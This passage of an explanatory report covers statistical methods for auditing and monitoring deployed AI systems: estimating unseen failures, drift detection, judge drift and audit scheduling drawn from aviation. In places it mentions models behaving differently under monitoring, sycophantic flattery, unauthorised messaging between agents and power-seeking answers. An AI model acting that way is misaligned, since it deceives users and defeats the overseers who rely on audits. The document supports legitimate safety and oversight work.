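Now suppose the auditors read 2,000 transcripts of the medicines assistant and do find failures of several kinds. Eight of these kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses that number to estimate the chance that the next transcript will show a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, and *n* is the number of transcripts. The result is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. If the transcripts are typical of real use, about 4,000 conversations a day contain a kind of failure the auditors have never seen.

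The formula counts those eight failures because each would have been new to the auditors if they had read its transcript last. The formula requires a random sample of independent transcripts, and this simple version also requires that each transcript show at most one kind of failure. The auditors must also decide what counts as a kind. If they treat wrong doses for children and wrong doses for adults as the same kind, fewer kinds may appear only once, which would lower the estimate even though the assistant is no safer.

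*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software testing by comparing testers to ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest. Ecologists use the rare species they have found to estimate how many species they have missed. In software testing, each generated input is like an insect, and its species can be the path it takes through the program.

Böhme ran an automated testing tool on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. The tool had found no crashes, but the low estimate gave the tester a reason to stop. In tests on six programs that took 8.2 months of computing time in total, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the tool ran more inputs. They apply only to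 inputs that the tool could generate, so they would not cover a fault that needed some other kind of input.

Counting paths also solves a problem that arises when an audit finds no failures. If auditors count only failures, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is far too reassuring. A crash on an untested path would be both a new path and a new failure, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a first failure.

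Auditors could do something similar with the medicines assistant by grouping everything it does, good or bad, and counting the groups with only one member. This would work less well for a failure that resembles normal behaviour, such as the maths tutor's overly easy exercises.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a system's real use falls in conditions that its data barely cover. In data from wearable sensors used to recognise people's activities, this share could grow sharply when the conditions were defined more realistically.

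*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop testing. Auditors who recalculate an ordinary limit after every transcript, and stop as soon as it looks low enough, may stop when it is low only by chance. The paper introduces a limit that remains valid however often auditors check it.

They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge's descriptions yielded 538 kinds of failure. Because they treated these sessions as the whole of real use, they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure at every point. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated audits, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout the first 3,000 sessions. The true chance was only about 15% at the start, but auditors needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that it was below 10%.

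Like the rule of three, the method also treats a new kind of failure the same way whether it is a misspelt drug name or a fatal dose. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to show up in any sample could do unlimited damage. For such failures, the company needs protection that doesn't depend on having seen them, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose.

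### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors can use this method, called capture-recapture, by having two teams search the same system independently. If the teams find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b*/*m*

Suppose one team finds 24 flaws in the medicines assistant and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 40. Together the teams have found 32, which leaves about 8 unfound.

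*Context Engineering* (2026) calls this formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. The paper uses it only as an after-the-fact interpretation of why repeated reviews of AI-assisted work catch defects that a single review misses.

The formula works if the flaws one team finds are no more or less likely than other flaws to be found by the other team. That condition fails when both teams look in the same places. Suppose the assistant has 40 flaws and both teams mostly test English conversations about common drugs. They again find 24 and 20 flaws, but now have 16 in common. The formula gives a total of 30, and since the teams have found 28 between them, the estimate of unfound flaws falls from 8 to 2, while the true number rises from 8 to 12.

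Shared tools can increase the overlap between two audit teams' findings even if the teams never speak to each other. Two teams that both started from Petri's standard seeds, which narrowed the agents' searches in AuditBench, might agree closely and miss the same flaws. Flaws that are easy to find also increase the overlap, because both teams will find them.

The opposite error occurs when teams specialise. If one team tests medical accuracy and the other tests privacy, they may find hardly any of the same flaws, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The formula is therefore unsuitable for the four organisations assessing OpenAI, which have different remits. A company that wants a useful estimate should give two teams the same scope but let them choose their own methods.

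### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

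Even a very rare failure becomes likely over enough queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The forecast works in four steps:

1. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set, typically 100 to 1,000 queries.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
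3. They fit a straight line to these scores, using the theory of extreme values, which predicts that the highest score will rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

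Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than whether the model gives useful instructions in any form. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points.

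A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough warning before release is much better than none. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but a popular chatbot might need a much larger one. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries. As with an investigator agent, the developer must first name the behaviour to look for.

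### How much a clean result should count

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or half that rate. The model then gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public safety test. The table uses Kaur's results to show the factor by which the odds shift towards the lower rate.

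| Higher of the two rates | Shift in the odds after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times |

A clean result is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. At a rate of 1%, it is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. But if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds.

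Searching better can help more than adding prompts. Kaur describes a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, which would otherwise take about 4,400 prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

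The AuditBench results give a rough idea of how much a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a fault. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a search that finds such faults 58% of the time, the highest average rate in that study. If the search never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 30%. With the 22% hit rate for the hardest type of model, it falls only to 44%. For a kind of fault that nobody has thought to plant, the hit rate is unknown and could be close to zero, in which case finding nothing should barely change the estimate.

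## How can slow change be told apart from noise?

To find out whether a system has got worse since its last audit, auditors must measure it again and compare the results. But results also vary by chance, and each step of a gradual failure can be smaller than this variation.

Suppose an energy supplier uses an AI system to read customers' emails and flag urgent ones, such as reports of a gas smell. Each week, staff test the system on 1,000 randomly chosen recent emails and compare its answers with their own. At first, the system gets 2% of the emails wrong.

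### Three kinds of drift

The system can become less accurate because the emails change, because more or fewer of them are urgent, or because the same kind of email comes to mean something different.

| What changes | Usual name | Example | Visible without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | More customers write in Polish | Yes |
| How often each outcome occurs | Label shift | A cold spell makes more emails urgent | Only indirectly, and with an assumption |
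| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Concept drift | An error code that used to be harmless now means the heating is off | No |

The supplier can see a change in the inputs without knowing the correct answers, for example by tracking which languages customers write in. It can also count the emails the system flags as urgent, but this count may differ from the number that are urgent. If the share flagged rises from 5% to 7%, there may be more emergencies, or the system may be raising more false alarms. Staff can estimate the true share of urgent emails from the flags only by assuming that urgent emails still look as they used to, and they need correct answers to check that assumption.

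Concept drift may not affect these counts at all. If customers have always sent a few emails about error codes, and the system has always treated them as routine, it will keep doing so after one of the codes becomes serious. The emails look the same and the system flags as many as before, so only someone who knows what happened to the customers can see the mistake.

Real changes often combine these types. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations or vaccines change its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change makes the system less accurate, whatever its type. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digits looked the least harmful to a human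 eye, but it was the only distortion that consistently reduced their model's accuracy. An alarm based on how much the inputs have changed could therefore go off for harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

### Fixed and moving baselines

If a system's true failure rate is *p* and auditors test *n* independent prompts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 2% and 1,000 prompts, this is about 0.44 percentage points. With weekly tests, the measured rate should therefore fall between about 1.6% and 2.4% in two weeks out of three, even if the true rate stays the same.

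Now suppose the true rate starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, reaching 2.1% in week 1, 2.2% in week 2, and 7.2% after a year.

Staff who compare each result with last week's will probably miss this drift. The difference between two results varies more than a single result does, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations ("three sigma"), which here means a jump of 1.9 points in one week. The drift contributes only 0.1 of those points. The chance of an alarm in any given week is about 1 in 440, compared with 1 in 740 if nothing were changing, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of drift.

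Comparing each result with the average of the previous 12 weeks is only slightly better. That average rises with the failure rate but lags six and a half weeks behind it, so the gap between them settles at about 0.65 points even as the failure rate keeps climbing. The retailer's quarterly refund checks, described earlier, failed because their baseline also moved with the system.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. If staff compare every result with the original 2%, the three-sigma limit is about 3.3%, and the average path crosses it in week 14. They do need to measure the baseline carefully, because a 2% figure from a single week's test could easily be wrong by one standard deviation. A baseline too high by that much would delay the alarm by at least four weeks.

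Fixed baselines are less suitable for systems that are meant to change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or receive inputs adapted to them. After a deliberate change, a company may need a new baseline, but it should also keep the old one to catch declines that build up over several changes.

### Adding up small excesses

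A three-sigma limit judges each week separately, so ten slightly bad weeks in a row do not count for any more than one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Its one-sided form, which looks only for increases, is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

Here *z*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which week *t*'s result exceeds the fixed baseline. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it. Staff subtract 0.5 each week so that chance variation does not accumulate, and they raise an alarm when the sum passes 5.

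| Week | True failure rate | Standard deviations above baseline | CUSUM on the average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 1.58 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.81 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 2.9% | 2.03 | 5.99 |

If results follow the average path exactly, the CUSUM alarms in week 9, five weeks before the fixed three-sigma limit. Real results scatter around that path, and one unlucky week can push either method over its limit early. With that scatter, the fixed limit has about an even chance of alarming by week 9 and the CUSUM typically alarms in about week 8, so the usual gain is closer to one week than five.

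A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. With a limit of 5, a system that isn't changing sets off a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. Lowering the limit to 4 would bring the alarm forward to week 8 on the average path, but false alarms would come about once in 340 weeks. Lowering it to 3 would bring the alarm forward by only one more week, and false alarms would come about once in 120 weeks.

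These figures assume that results follow a bell curve. Counts of rare failures are slightly lopsided, with more very bad weeks than the curve predicts, so false alarms are more frequent. For the three-sigma limit with a fixed baseline, they would occur about once in 410 weeks instead of once in 740.

### Looking as often as one likes

An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. If the supplier runs a fresh test each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried a similar practice, repeating the test on a rolling window whenever a new result arrived. On simulated streams in which nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another.

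A CUSUM has a known average time between false alarms, but it will raise one eventually if it runs for long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. It works in three steps:

1. Before release, auditors test the system and calculate an upper bound, *U*, on its original error rate.
2. After each new result, they calculate a lower bound, *L*ₜ, on its average error rate since release.
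3. They raise an alarm when *L*ₜ > *U* + ε, where ε is the increase they are willing to tolerate.

If the average error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of a false alarm stays within a limit the auditors choose, such as 5%, no matter how often they check or how long they continue.

One way to construct such a guarantee is to treat monitoring as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each new result against the claim that the system is as good as before, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching £20 is good evidence against the claim. The gambler can check the winnings at any time, because the 1 in 20 limit covers the whole game.

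This protection makes the test slower to detect gradual change. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for a drifting rate by monitoring the average since release, which lags behind the current rate. If the supplier tolerated an increase of 0.5 points, the true average would not pass 2.5% until week 10, when the current rate would already be 3%. The margins in *U* and *L*ₜ would delay the alarm further.

Auditors can reduce the lag by starting a new test with every result and raising an alarm when any test does. They then lose the lifetime guarantee, but they can still set a minimum average time between false alarms. Small changes take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method whose expected delay varies inversely with how much the change raises the error rate. A gradual failure barely raises the error rate at first, so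 some delay is unavoidable.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Apparent drift can come from the test itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 was far worse in June at identifying whether a number was prime. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was declining, and some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

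All 500 numbers in that first test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Switching from one guess to the other looks like a large drop in accuracy if the test contains only primes, but a large gain if it contains none. They concluded that neither version was working out the answer, and that the original study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

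A later version of the study adds 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because many were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30.

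The June version of GPT-4 had certainly stopped reasoning step by step when the prompt asked it to, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed the missing reasoning and accepted that such changes can break products built on a model, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. Auditors can measure answer length without knowing the correct answers, but length alone could not show whether the model had become worse.

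In a programming task, the study failed any answer whose code would not run exactly as the model had written it. The June version often added text around the code, so it could fail even when the code was right. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

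The energy supplier could make the same mistake if it tested only urgent emails. A system that started flagging every email would then appear to have become perfect. Staff should include both urgent and non-urgent emails in the test, and track missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

### Watching commercial services every hour

Comparing two versions also can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore put the same questions to ChatGPT every month and, for some tasks, every day. Frequent testing can be expensive, though. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

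Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

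They used it to monitor 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. They found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without an independent record, nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the 37 were real or how many other changes the method missed.

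The method also compares each day's responses with the previous day's, and reports a change only if the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This suits a search for sudden replacements, but could miss a model that changed a little every day. Comparing each day's responses with stored ones from the first week would help. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another approach that uses the same ordinary prompts throughout and a test that stays valid under continuous monitoring. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with services that don't reveal probabilities.

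Neither approach shows whether a change is harmful. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

### Changing judges, leaked prompts and late answers

Checking 1,000 emails a week by hand is expensive, so the supplier might use another language model as a judge. But if the judge's provider updates that model, the scores may fall even though the email system has not changed. An update that makes the judge more lenient would be worse, because it could hide a real decline.

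Li's solution is to keep a set of old answers that people have already scored, called anchors, and have the current judge score them again at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this on streams built from two datasets of answers with human ratings. Replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge raised most scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five ordinary answers, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Li also gave a judge stricter instructions, which could make a healthy system look worse. When set to wait longest before deciding, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

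The method needs enough anchors. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, 50 anchors and a quarter as many re-scorings, it wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs. These results come from one author's simulations, and live traffic may be messier. The human scores must also remain a good standard, which they might not if the supplier changed its definition of "urgent".

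Fixed test prompts can leak into a model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor list this problem, known as contamination, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. If the email system had trained on the test prompts, its failure rate on them could stay at 2% while it rose in real use. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could also recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. The supplier largely avoids both problems by drawing new emails each week, but some weeks' emails will be harder than others. A reasonable compromise is to replace a few prompts at a time and run the old and new ones together for a while to see whether the new ones are harder.

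Correct answers can also arrive late or not at all, as Vadlamani and colleagues note. Suppose the supplier learns whether an email was urgent only when an engineer reports back six weeks later. The CUSUM alarm that was due in week 9 then comes in week 15, when the failure rate is 3.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still works with late answers, but it can't remove the delay. If engineers visit only customers whose emails the system flagged, the supplier may never learn about the emergencies it missed.

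*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends that test to cases where few correct answers are available. The method has a model label many cases, then uses a small number of correct answers to estimate how far off its labels are. Suppose a model checks 20,000 emails and finds that the system got 1.5% of them wrong. Staff and the model then both check another 500. Staff find 12 errors and the model finds 8, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.3%.

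The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the model's labels are, although poor labels will probably make the test slower. Methods that use no correct answers must assume that the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to check.

### Small groups and too many alarms

Suppose 2% of the supplier's emails are in Welsh, and the system's failure rate on them jumps from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises by only 0.36 points, which is less than one standard deviation. The weekly test contains about 20 Welsh emails. In most weeks the system used to get none of them wrong, and it would now get about four wrong, but staff would notice this only if they counted the Welsh emails separately. The effect of Anthropic's first infrastructure bug in 2025 was diluted in a similar way.

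In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the answers. Monitoring each topic separately made the decline detectable with the same amount of checking.

An average can also hide failures in long conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend assessing whole interactions instead of single messages. A chatbot company could therefore chart the failure rate by a message's position in the conversation as well as by week, which might have revealed how ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations.

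Every extra group or measure also brings false alarms. If the supplier follows 50 groups on four measures each, it has 200 charts. With three-sigma limits, the charts would together produce about one false alarm every four weeks. With ordinary 5% tests, they would produce ten a week, and staff would probably soon stop investigating them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

The supplier could keep the combined false-alarm rate for all 200 charts as low as it was for one by raising the limit to about 4.35 standard deviations. The average path would then cross the limit in week 20 instead of week 14, even if every group had 1,000 test prompts a week. It would be better to let only a few measures, such as missed gas leaks, set off alarms, and have someone regularly check the other charts for lines that keep climbing.

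## How often must an audit be repeated?

The energy supplier tests its email system every week, but most auditors visit far less often. A failure that starts just after one visit can cause harm before the next. The safe interval between audits depends mainly on how fast a fault grows once it is detectable. Aircraft engineers have worked on this problem for decades.

### The detection window

A worn bearing usually starts to vibrate before it seizes. Maintenance engineers call the first detectable sign of trouble a potential failure (P), and the point at which the part stops doing its job a functional failure (F). The time between the two is the P-F interval, or more plainly, the detection window. John Moubray coined the term "P-F interval", according to Assetivity's *Is the PF Interval relevant in the world of big data?*

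The usual rule, which comes from reliability-centred maintenance, is to inspect at intervals of no more than half the window between a fault becoming detectable and causing harm. Reliability-centred maintenance is a method of choosing a maintenance task for each way a machine can fail. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination* describes the rule as good enough for low-risk failures. If the interval were as long as the window, a fault that became detectable just after one inspection might not be found until it caused harm. With an interval of half the window, the next inspection leaves at least half the window for repairs, and if it misses the fault, there is time for one more inspection.

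Suppose the energy supplier decides that its email system becomes dangerous when it gets 5% of emails wrong. With the slow drift described earlier, that happens in week 30. A single test of 1,000 emails has an even chance of raising the alarm by week 14, which leaves a window of about 16 weeks, so the supplier should test at least every eight weeks. Testing 4,000 emails at a time would lower the alarm limit from 3.3% to about 2.7%. The window would then open in week 7 and last 23 weeks, so the supplier could test less often.

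The interval depends mainly on the window between a fault's first sign and the point where it becomes dangerous, and much less on how often the fault occurs. A fault that appears once in ten years still needs weekly inspections if it becomes dangerous two weeks after the first sign. In a model plan in its maintenance manual, NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for aircraft and their equipment, forbids analysts to use the average time between failures as the window. Windows also vary between identical parts. In the manual's example, three items have windows of 650, 700 and 920 hours. Where safety is at stake, NAVAIR tells analysts to use the shortest.

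### Several chances to find one fault

An inspection can miss a fault that is present. If each inspection has a chance *p* of finding the fault, and the inspections are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a fault takes a year to go from detectable to harmful, and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it. One inspection in that year misses half of these faults, while four miss about 6%.

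| Chance that one inspection finds the fault | Missed by 1 | Missed by 2 | Missed by 4 | Missed by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 22% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 5% |

The bottom row uses the average hit rate of the AuditBench agents against the hardest type of model. At that rate, even monthly audits would miss one fault in twenty.

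NAVAIR turns the formula round to find how many inspections must fit into the window:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here *P* is the owner's acceptable risk of missing the fault. Reliabilityweb applies this to a structure with 12 bolts, which could collapse and kill someone if four of them failed. The window is the two years after the first bolt starts to loosen, an inspector notices a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000. This requires five inspections in two years, or one about every five months. The half-window rule would allow a year between inspections.

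### Cracks in aircraft

Aviation applies the same reasoning to metal fatigue. Each flight pressurises the cabin and stretches the fuselage slightly, and over thousands of flights this can start cracks and make them grow. Engineers accept that some cracks will form, so they use a method called damage tolerance to work out how fast a crack grows and how much strength the structure has left. Inspectors can then find the crack before it becomes dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration has required this method for new types of aeroplane since 1978, according to its *Airworthiness standards*.

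Engineers start with the smallest crack that an inspection can reliably find, calculate how many flights it would take to reach a dangerous length, and schedule several inspections within that period. Suppose inspectors can find a 2 mm crack, the crack doubles in length every 5,000 flights, and it becomes dangerous at 32 mm. The crack must double four times to reach that length, which takes 20,000 flights, so inspecting every 5,000 flights gives about four chances to find it. If inspectors could find only cracks of 8 mm or more, they would have just 10,000 flights in which to find it.

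The date of the first inspection needs its own calculation, because a new aircraft may already contain a flaw. The FAA (1998) proposed basing that date on how long a crack takes to grow from a defect that factory checks would probably miss.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed safely on Maui.

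The aircraft had made 89,680 flights averaging about 24 minutes each, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load where two panels of skin overlapped. As the glue came loose, the rivets took over the load, and small cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the FAA that many such cracks had quickly linked up.

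The fuselage could have tolerated any one of these cracks. Its designers expected a growing crack to stop at reinforcing straps, where the skin would flap open and release the air in a controlled way. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* notes that this should have limited the damage to about 40 inches, but that the design did not account for cracks at many sites. A detection window calculated for a single crack is too long for a row of them, because several short cracks can join into one long crack almost at once.

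The designers' expectation had also kept the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. Its planners left out any structure whose damage would be obvious, and they assumed that flapping skin would be obvious. This detection assumption failed even though the damage was visible. A passenger had noticed a crack as she boarded flight 243 but didn't tell the crew.

Aloha's aircraft made about one and a half times as many flights between their heaviest inspections as Boeing's schedule intended. The airline did these inspections every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000, but its short hops added flights at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed, and fatigue depends mostly on the number of flights. The airline also took eight years to complete the full inspection and split it into 52 separate packages, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. The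 NTSB criticised both practices.

The FAA no longer relies on inspections alone where widespread cracking of this kind is possible. FAA's *AC 25.571-1D* requires manufacturers to show that such cracking is unlikely within a set limit on the aircraft's life. Inspections can supplement replacing parts but can't substitute for it. Even so, in 2011 a five-foot tear opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 at 34,000 feet. AIN's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011) reported fatigue cracks at no fewer than 42 of the 58 rivet holes along the fracture. Misshapen holes pointed to a manufacturing flaw, which can make cracks start much earlier than an inspection schedule assumes.

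### When every inspection has the same blind spot

Five months before the accident, Aloha had inspected and repaired a different joint on the same aircraft. Two inspectors checked it separately by eye, and staff said they had also tested the rivets with an electrical probe, though the test isn't in the records. Investigators later found cracks in that joint that the inspectors could have seen.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the airlines' trade association suggests several reasons why inspectors may have missed cracks. They had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, probably at night, and someone who has found no cracks in hundreds of rivets will naturally stop expecting any. The inspector who found the cracks that Aloha did repair had only two hours of formal training in the inspection techniques, as did the colleague who first taught him. A second inspector is less useful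 if he is equally tired and poorly trained.

The formula above assumes that inspections are independent, and it greatly underestimates how many faults are missed if they aren't. Suppose an inspection finds 50% of faults overall, but a fifth of all faults are of a kind it can never find, so it finds 62.5% of the others. Four inspections would then miss about 22% of faults instead of 6%, and no number of inspections would bring the share missed below 20%.

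Four quarterly audits of an AI system may share a blind spot if they use the same test questions and the same judge model. In the benefits office, auditors who tested only the assistant could come every week without noticing that the reviewers had stopped reading. The flight 243 investigation found a similar gap. The FAA had ordered inspections of only one pair of the 737's joints, although Boeing had advised airlines to check the others too, and a different joint gave way. More frequent inspections of the first pair would not have helped. Once a few audits have found nothing, a company will usually learn more from changing the auditors' methods, or where they look, than from repeating the same audit.

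### Months, updates or conversations

Aloha measured its inspection interval in hours when it should have counted flights. An AI company that schedules audits by the month could make the same mistake. If the benefits office doubled its caseload, its reviewers might stop reading the drafts after half as many months. The retailer's complaint summaries lose detail in each round, so the number of rounds matters more than the date.

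The abilities of AI systems also change quickly. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between annual audits, enough to go from one hour to a full working day. A model that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and its developer may have improved the safeguards in the meantime. But an auditor who tested the model on one-hour tasks has little evidence about how it would behave during an eight-hour task.

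Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audit findings about a model go out of date fastest, because its design and the methods of attacking it keep changing. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. The paper also puts the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits.

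### Calendars, triggers and continuous checks

A company can audit at fixed dates, after particular changes, or continuously.

| Schedule | Works best for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Slow change that no event marks, such as reviewers losing interest | Anything that starts and does harm between two dates |
| After a change or incident | Faults that an update introduces | Gradual change, and updates the company doesn't know about |
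| Continuous monitoring | Fast change in something the company already measures | Anything nobody thought to measure |

Brundage and colleagues would use all three: periodic audits for governance and safety culture, reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Under this rule, the retailer's March pass would have expired when its supplier switched models in April.

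Some of the earlier cases allow a rough estimate of the window in hindsight. The first unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents came 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak. The half-window rule would have required inspections at least every 30 days, and a quarterly audit could have missed the whole build-up. The first of Claude's infrastructure bugs affected very few requests for 24 days before a routine change made it much worse, which suggests checking every 12 days. The sycophantic GPT-4o flattered people from the first day, so it had practically no window after release and only a test beforehand could have protected all of its users.

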